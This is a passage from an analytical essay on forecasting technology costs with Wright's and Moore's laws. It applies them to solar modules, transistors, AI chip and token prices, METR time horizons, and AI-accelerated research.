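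Anyone who prefers Wright's law for a period of slowing growth needs a forecast of the slowdown. The usual tool is an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off at a ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, shows that standard fitting methods tend to underestimate the ceiling, because early data contain little information about where growth will stop. The bias can persist after 30% of the curve has been observed, and the estimates vary widely.

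To correct the estimated ceiling, Wagenvoort simulates many adoption histories from the fitted curve, measures how far the standard method underestimates their known ceilings, and adjusts the real estimate accordingly. For the main forecasts, Wagenvoort uses an asymmetric S-curve and draws on the growth of 120 earlier technologies. Wagenvoort and colleagues report that point forecasts made this way are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead, once a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling.

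A deployment error of that size has little effect on a cost forecast. Doubling cumulative production lowers solar's expected price by 23%. If a factor of two is taken as one standard deviation of the deployment error, and that error is independent of cost shocks, the ten-year forecast band for solar modules widens by about 9% on the logarithmic scale.

The forecast for solar in 2050 is much less certain than that. Wagenvoort's thesis gives a median of roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90% interval from 13 to 470, a factor of 36. The working paper based on it has a similar median, but its interval spans only a factor of 16. The two share the same data and most of the same method, so the width of a deployment forecast's interval evidently depends a good deal on modelling choices.

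### Does production lower costs?

A forecaster can use the link between experience and cost without knowing what causes it, but a government that subsidises production to make a technology cheaper needs to know whether production lowers the cost. Way and colleagues used probabilistic cost forecasts to compare a fast energy transition, a slow one and none, and concluded that the fast transition would probably save trillions of dollars even without counting climate damage. Deployment differs between these scenarios, so the estimated savings depend on how much of the cost decline deployment causes.

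Causation can also run from cost to production. When a product gets cheaper for any reason, people buy more of it, and cumulative production grows faster. The economist William Nordhaus argued in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014) that this makes it very hard to separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway, and that estimates of learning are generally too high.

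A simplified version of the argument needs only steady trends. Suppose log cost falls by h a year regardless of production, while learning changes it by ω for each unit of growth in log experience. If log experience grows by r a year, then

yearly change in log cost = ωr − h

An analyst who leaves out the time trend divides this by r and gets

measured exponent = ω − h/r

When cost falls at a rate h for reasons unrelated to production, and production grows at a rate r, the measured exponent is more negative than the true one by h/r. If production has no effect on cost (ω = 0), cost falls by 0.10 a year and production grows at solar's rate of 0.318 a year, the measured exponent is −0.31. This corresponds to a learning rate of 20%, the classic textbook figure.

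Adding a time trend to the regression solves the problem in principle, but experience usually grows too smoothly to separate its effect from that of time. This is probably why Nordhaus's own hybrid rule did badly in the hindcasts.

The table shows how much the forecast depends on the answer. Its entries are median solar module prices after ten years, as fractions of the starting price. All three rows match solar's past equally well and give the same forecast if experience keeps growing at its past rate.

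| Source of the past decline | Growth at half the past rate | Growth at the past rate | Growth at twice the past rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from experience | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Half experience, half time | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| All from time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Funk and Magee (2015) challenged the role of production more directly in *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production*. They studied 13 technologies that improved greatly before anyone sold them. Researchers achieved these gains in the laboratory by creating new materials, changing processes and making features smaller. An experience curve can't explain these gains, because there was no commercial production. Their cases show that rapid progress doesn't require production, but production may still have an effect once a product is on the market, when manufacturers can find savings that laboratory researchers wouldn't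 look for.

### Evidence from the Second World War

Separating the two explanations requires a period in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not simply rise with time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) analyses such a period in American military production. The government ordered equipment because it was at war, so falling prices were not the main reason orders rose. The rapid build-up also weakened the usual correlation between experience and time, which made it possible to estimate both effects together.

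They attributed the fall in costs roughly equally to growing experience and to a time trend independent of it. Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude from the study that stimulating demand does lower prices, but that Wright's law and a plain exponential trend predict about equally well. The second conclusion is partly why they use Moore's law in their main forecasts.

This is much better evidence of cause than a fitted curve from peacetime, but the even split is approximate and may not apply elsewhere. Wartime factories made huge numbers of fairly standard products within a few years, whereas solar modules improved over decades of research. The time trend could also include learning that spread between manufacturers, which would be an effect of production even though it does not show up in a single product's experience.

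If the wartime split held for solar modules, the true learning rate would be about 12% instead of 23%. Doubling the growth rate of experience would then cut the median price after ten years from 0.30 to 0.16 of its starting level, compared with 0.09 if experience were the only cause. A subsidy programme planned on the usual experience curve would still make modules cheaper, but they would cost almost twice as much as its planners expected.

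## Computing and AI trends

Lafond and colleagues included several computing products in their tests but forecast future prices only for solar modules. Few, if any, published studies of AI or computing power seem to use their method or Farmer and Lafond's version of Moore's law. Most AI forecasters extrapolate trends in other ways. The prediction intervals for chips below are therefore illustrations, calculated by applying the formula for forecast error to other people's data.

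### Transistors ten years ahead

Lafond and colleagues' transistor series has 38 years of prices, so m = 37. The experience exponent is −0.849, so the price falls by 44% with each doubling of experience. Log experience grew by 0.582 a year, and the volatility was 0.226.

If experience keeps growing at that rate, it rises about 340-fold in ten years. The expected change in log price is −0.849 × 5.82 = −4.94, so the median price is about 140 times lower. The bracketed term τ + τ²/m is 12.7, and with ρ = 0.19 the standard deviation is 0.94. The 95% interval runs from 22 to 890 times lower.

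The top of that range is 40 times the bottom, compared with about 11 times for solar modules over the same horizon. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve quickly tend to have volatile prices. But a large fall in price is much safer to predict for transistors than for solar, because the downward drift in transistor prices is so large compared with their volatility.

The interval depends on the choice of ρ. The transistor series' own autocorrelation is −0.143, and using that value narrows the range to between 37 and 530 times cheaper. The assumed growth of experience affects the forecast more. If log experience grows half as fast, the median price is only 12 times lower. Lafond and colleagues' table gives the length of the transistor series but not its dates, so this example can't be checked against later prices.

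### Three years of AI chips

The record for AI chips is much shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the average dollar spent on these chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The transistor series implies 64% more transistors per dollar each year.

At 49% a year, performance per dollar would rise 7.3-fold in five years. If volatility is 0.24, as it was for transistors under Moore's law, and ρ is 0.19, the 95% interval for the five-year gain runs from 1.1-fold to 49-fold with three past changes. With forty past changes and the same assumptions, it would run from 2.1-fold to 26-fold, because the term τ + τ²/m falls from 13.3 to 5.6.

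The shorter record would give an even wider interval if the volatility also had to be estimated from those three changes. Student's t distribution would then replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 4.30, and the interval would run from a ninefold loss of performance per dollar to a gain of several hundredfold, which makes the forecast almost useless.

Monthly data would improve the estimate of volatility but not the estimate of drift, which depends only on the first and last prices. Three years contain 36 monthly changes, and a five-year horizon is 60 months, so the bracket becomes 60 + 60²/36 = 160. If the shocks are independent, each month has a twelfth of the yearly variance, and 160/12 is 13.3, the same as with yearly data. The better volatility estimate reduces the multiplier from 4.30 to 2.03.

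For AI chips, even that improvement is doubtful, because the shocks aren't independent. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Most of the improvement since 2023 therefore came in one jump, and a forecaster who fitted the trend in mid-2024 would have found almost no progress.

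Errors in such trends also affect forecasts of AI itself. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Allowing for algorithms to become more efficient, it gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A later model by Davidson gave 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, reports that compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson's model assumed. With updated inputs, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

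### The price of what?

An experience curve needs a unit of output that stays the same over time, and chips are a poor unit because their performance improves. The price of Nvidia's flagship AI chip rose sixfold between 2016 and 2022, from $5,700 to $34,000, but the price per unit of computation fell to one-seventeenth of its 2016 level, according to Epoch AI.

AI service prices are even harder to forecast. Companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Flagship prices followed no usable exponential trend, partly because models that reason at length before answering cost far more. Because Du defined the tiers partly by price, a model that becomes cheap enough can drop into a lower tier, and the trend within a tier then misses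 part of the decline.

Buyers want results, and better models produce more with each token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. They calculated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

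Some of this decline came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. This left an improvement of about threefold per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate for the science test as 3.22-fold, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

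The table extends these rates for five years, purely to show how much the choice of unit matters.

| Unit | Source | Yearly improvement in price | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Epoch AI | 1.49-fold | 7-fold |
| Token, mid-range model | Du | 1.6-fold | 9-fold |
| Token, economy model | Du | 1.9-fold | 23-fold |
| Fixed test score, algorithms only | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2-fold | 350-fold |
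| Fixed test score, all causes | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 3,000- to 100,000-fold |

Over five years, the ends of the confidence interval for the algorithmic estimate compound to 9-fold and 14,000-fold. That range covers only the uncertainty about the past rate, and future shocks would widen it. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their trends to price levels and treated the errors as independent, an approach Lafond and colleagues avoided. The Gundlach intervals therefore describe how fast prices fell in the past and shouldn't be read as prediction intervals.

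The rate at which cost falls also depends on which score is held fixed. On the science test, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A forecaster who extends the rate for today's best models over a decade assumes that their level of performance will keep getting cheaper at the same pace once it is ordinary. The difference between the bands suggests that it won't, although the bands also contain different models.

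*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) contrasts two earlier estimates of how quickly AI has become more efficient. The computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or 0.75 halvings a year. The price of using a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024, or about 4.1 halvings a year. Only the second figure includes hardware prices and profit margins.

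None of these trends predicts users' spending. While a fixed level of performance got cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew larger and used more reasoning tokens.

### What counts as experience

To apply Wright's law to AI, forecasters also need a measure of experience, and they disagree about which to use. Much of their argument concerns time horizons rather than prices. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The generalised Moore's law can describe how time horizons change, since it requires only a steady trend in their logarithms.

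METR's extrapolation uses calendar time. The AI Futures Project instead relates time horizons to "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. A trend in calendar time doesn't account for two possible changes in the pace of progress. The project's forecasters argue that chip production, investment and hiring can't keep growing at recent rates, which would slow progress, and that automating AI research could speed it up.

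One commenter on the AI Futures Project's paper thought a straight line over time would still do better until those effects became large. The commenter suggested the same exercise would have failed for semiconductors in 1990, and plotted Moore's law against several measures. Cumulative investment fitted notably better than annual revenue and investment, but the calendar year fitted slightly better still. The charts stopped at 2010, and the commenter expected cumulative investment to do better after that, as investment slowed.

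One reply asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a massive change would break it. Another commenter cited Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts in favour of Wright's law for new fields, and wondered whether experience in AI should mean cumulative hours of chip use or total AI use, adjusted for quality. A third thought the two sides were discussing different things. In this commenter's view, the cost per token should follow an experience curve in the number of tokens served, whereas time horizons depend on how much computation goes into a model.

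I find this last distinction persuasive. Serving tokens gives engineers practice at serving tokens cheaply, but it is much less clear why it would let a model complete longer tasks. The semiconductor charts are weak evidence either way because investment and time rose together for most of the period, as they did for most of the 51 technologies.

The learning rate for AI chips depends heavily on how experience is measured. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative computing power grows at the same rate, a yearly gain of 49% in performance per dollar corresponds to a learning rate of 26%. But part of that growth comes from better chips, and spending has grown only about 1.7-fold a year. Measured against cumulative spending, the learning rate is 41%. Both figures describe the same trend, so a learning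 rate for AI is hard to interpret unless the forecaster states the measure of experience.

If log spending grew half as fast, Wright's law would predict that performance per dollar would rise about 22% a year, or 2.7-fold over five years, while Moore's law would still predict a 7.3-fold rise over the same period.

Research might have its own experience curve. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's paper, building on an observation by Tamay Besiroglu, reported that training speed followed a power law in the number of tries rather than in calendar time. Speed rose about 25-fold in under two years. However, all 58 data points are records, so failed attempts don't count as experience and every point is necessarily an improvement.

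### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do if computation drives progress. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also use compute, while new ideas may become harder to find. When compute for experiments grows steadily, efficiency settles into steady growth at a proportional rate. If compute for training and for experiments grow together, then

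growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. This has the same form as Wright's law in yearly changes, with compute in place of experience. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

As a partial check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. After they allowed for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so the comparison doesn't test whether more compute leads to better algorithms.

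They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. They present the scenario mainly as an illustration, and it excludes the possibility that AI improves its own software fast enough to make up for scarce compute.

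### When the trend itself changes

The 2029 date assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, as they had from 2019 to 2025. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated estimates, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, so growth had not yet slowed.

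The change in rate makes a large difference even over short periods. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 7 hours by November 2026. METR's estimates for public models reach 27 hours, although these come from a newer and harder set of tasks. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach one month (about 170 working hours) in the second half of 2027.

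This acceleration also suggests that Whitfill and colleagues' c is not constant. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year throughout the period since 2020. If compute grew steadily while the logarithmic growth rate of time horizons roughly doubled, c must have changed. Reasoning models are a likely reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted withheld data, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Its researchers attribute the acceleration to reasoning models.

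The trend in token prices may also have changed. Du found a break in May 2024, when competition intensified, with a p-value of 0.005. This p-value overstates the evidence because Du tested many dates and reported the one with the strongest result. But Gundlach and colleagues' data begin only a month before the break, so the rapid decline they found may reflect a price war as much as a lasting trend.

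The clearest recent case is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published a record of its base models' loss, a measure of their prediction errors, in November 2026. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. A forecaster who had fitted a constant drift to the earlier years would be off by six times the normal yearly step after a full year at the new pace. A 95% interval would include such a miss only if the yearly volatility were about 2.7 times the step, and a series that volatile would rarely show a steady trend for four years.

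The error formula allows for a drift that is constant but imperfectly known. Suppose instead that the yearly step grows by δ each year. A forecaster who averages the past m steps then misses the value τ years ahead by

δτ(τ + m)/2

in logarithms, on top of the usual error. With δ = 0.1, a five-year forecast based on three past changes is too low by a factor of about 7, and one based on ten past changes by a factor of about 43. A longer record narrows the band when the drift is constant, but when progress is accelerating it makes the forecast worse, because the older data describe a slower period.

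AI could produce this kind of acceleration by speeding up its own development. Under constant drift, the expected improvement next year doesn't depend on how good the technology already is. But if AI systems do part of the research, better systems help researchers find the next improvement sooner, so the yearly improvement grows with capability.

The strength of this feedback is uncertain. METR (2026) cites two self-reported estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity: about fourfold, from Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, and about twofold, from METR's own research. Both sources advise great caution. Progress also speeds up by less than productivity does, because researchers still have to wait for experiments that need scarce computing power. In late 2025, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the overall speed-up of software research at only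 1.1-fold.

The history of semiconductors suggests that feedback doesn't always bend the curve. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet Moore's law stayed close to a straight line for decades. One commenter suggested that the help from better tools may have roughly cancelled the growing difficulty of each improvement. AI could follow the same pattern, but automating most of the research would be a much larger change than giving engineers better design software.

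Forecasters can model the feedback explicitly, as the AI Futures Project does, but they must then estimate quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly AI systems improve at choosing experiments. The project acknowledges that many of its estimates are intuitive guesses. Between April and December 2025, its median forecast for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new data.
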